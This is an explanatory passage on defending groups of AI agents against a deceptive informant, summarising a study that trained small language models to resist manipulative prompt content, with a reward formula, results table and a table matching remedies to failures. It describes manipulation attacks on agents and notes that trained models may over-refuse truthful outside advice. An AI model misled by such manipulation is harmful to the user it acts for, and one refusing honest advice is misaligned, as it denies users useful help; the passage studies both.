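In the five-receiver game, the receivers have no private evidence to pool, so they lose little by not debating the report, but they still need to know where the others are going. A designer could have each receiver privately state how likely the report is to be true, then announce one common plan based on the average. The receivers then wouldn't make the informant's claim seem more credible by repeating it to each other, and they would still know where to meet.

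### Training the receivers

Training could make a receiver harder to mislead without any change to the game. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small language models to act for a user in dealings with someone whose interests may differ from the user's. In one part of the training, the model chooses between options such as investment funds, using the user's requirements and a set of authorised sources. The prompt also contains manipulative material, such as an invented expert endorsement or a false deadline. The correct choice is the one the authorised sources support.

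The reward depends on the choice and the reasons the model gives. If *D* is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and *F* is the average degree to which genuine evidence supports the stated reasons, from 0 to 1, the reward is

−1 + 1.5*D* + 0.5*F*

A correct choice receives a reward of 1 if its reasons are well supported and 0.5 if they are unsupported. A wrong choice receives at most −0.5. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

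The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to reason about loyalty. The table shows how often each model made the correct choice despite the manipulation:

| Model | No remedy | Loyalty prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Marin 8B | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 87% | not trained |

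Training helped all three small models, but the prompt alone helped Qwen more. The prompt did not help the two larger models, which were already better than most of the trained ones. Training Qwen on mathematics did not make it reliably harder to manipulate, so general skill does not seem to be a substitute.

The trained models' stated reasons became much better supported, with average scores of 91% to 99%, partly because the models gave fewer reasons. When the models still made mistakes, they mostly avoided the invented claims but drew the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. Huang and colleagues call this decision drift.

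The models clearly still used legitimate information from the authorised sources, because they could not have chosen correctly more often without it. The experiment does not show whether they would still use truthful advice from the other party, because the manipulative material was designed to contain no useful information. A model that learned to ignore everything outside the authorised sources would have lost nothing. In an informant game, the informant is the only source, so such a model would stay at home every time.

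Suppose training turns a group that follows every report into one that refuses 90% of false reports and 40% of true ones. If the group gets 4 for following a true report, 2 for refusing a report and 0 for following a false one, training earns it 1.8 more on average with a saboteur and 0.8 less with an honest informant. Training therefore raises average earnings only if the prior probability that the informant is honest is below about 0.69. At 0.6 it raises them from 2.4 to 2.64, but at 0.9 it lowers them from 3.6 to 3.06. To find out whether training helps or hurts, a trainer would need prompts in which the outside advice is true and changes the best choice, mixed with prompts in which it is false.

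The training also taught models not to reveal facts that the other party could exploit. Qwen's leakage score fell from 58% to 19%, while its success at the user's task rose from 52% to 60%. Such training could help receivers who might otherwise reveal too much while questioning a saboteur.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A designer should first find out why a group loses money, because a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

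| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about saboteurs | Following reports when the prior is below the threshold | Refusing honest advice |
| Several informants and a majority rule | One saboteur misleading a group in a mostly honest pool | Over-trust if the informants share a type; miscoordination if receivers hear different ones |
| Two informants who can contradict each other | Slanted advice from informants who want the group to travel | Vetoes of honest advice by a saboteur |
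| Checking the facts | Acting on false claims | Overspending on honest informants; rejecting true claims that nobody else can confirm |
| Reputation and gossip | Repeated lies that the outcome exposes | Deniable lies, patient deception and false accusations |
| Restricting talk | Treating repetition as evidence | Failure to pool scattered evidence; miscoordination if receivers cannot share plans |
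| Training receivers | Accepting familiar kinds of manipulation | Ignoring truthful advice from outside |
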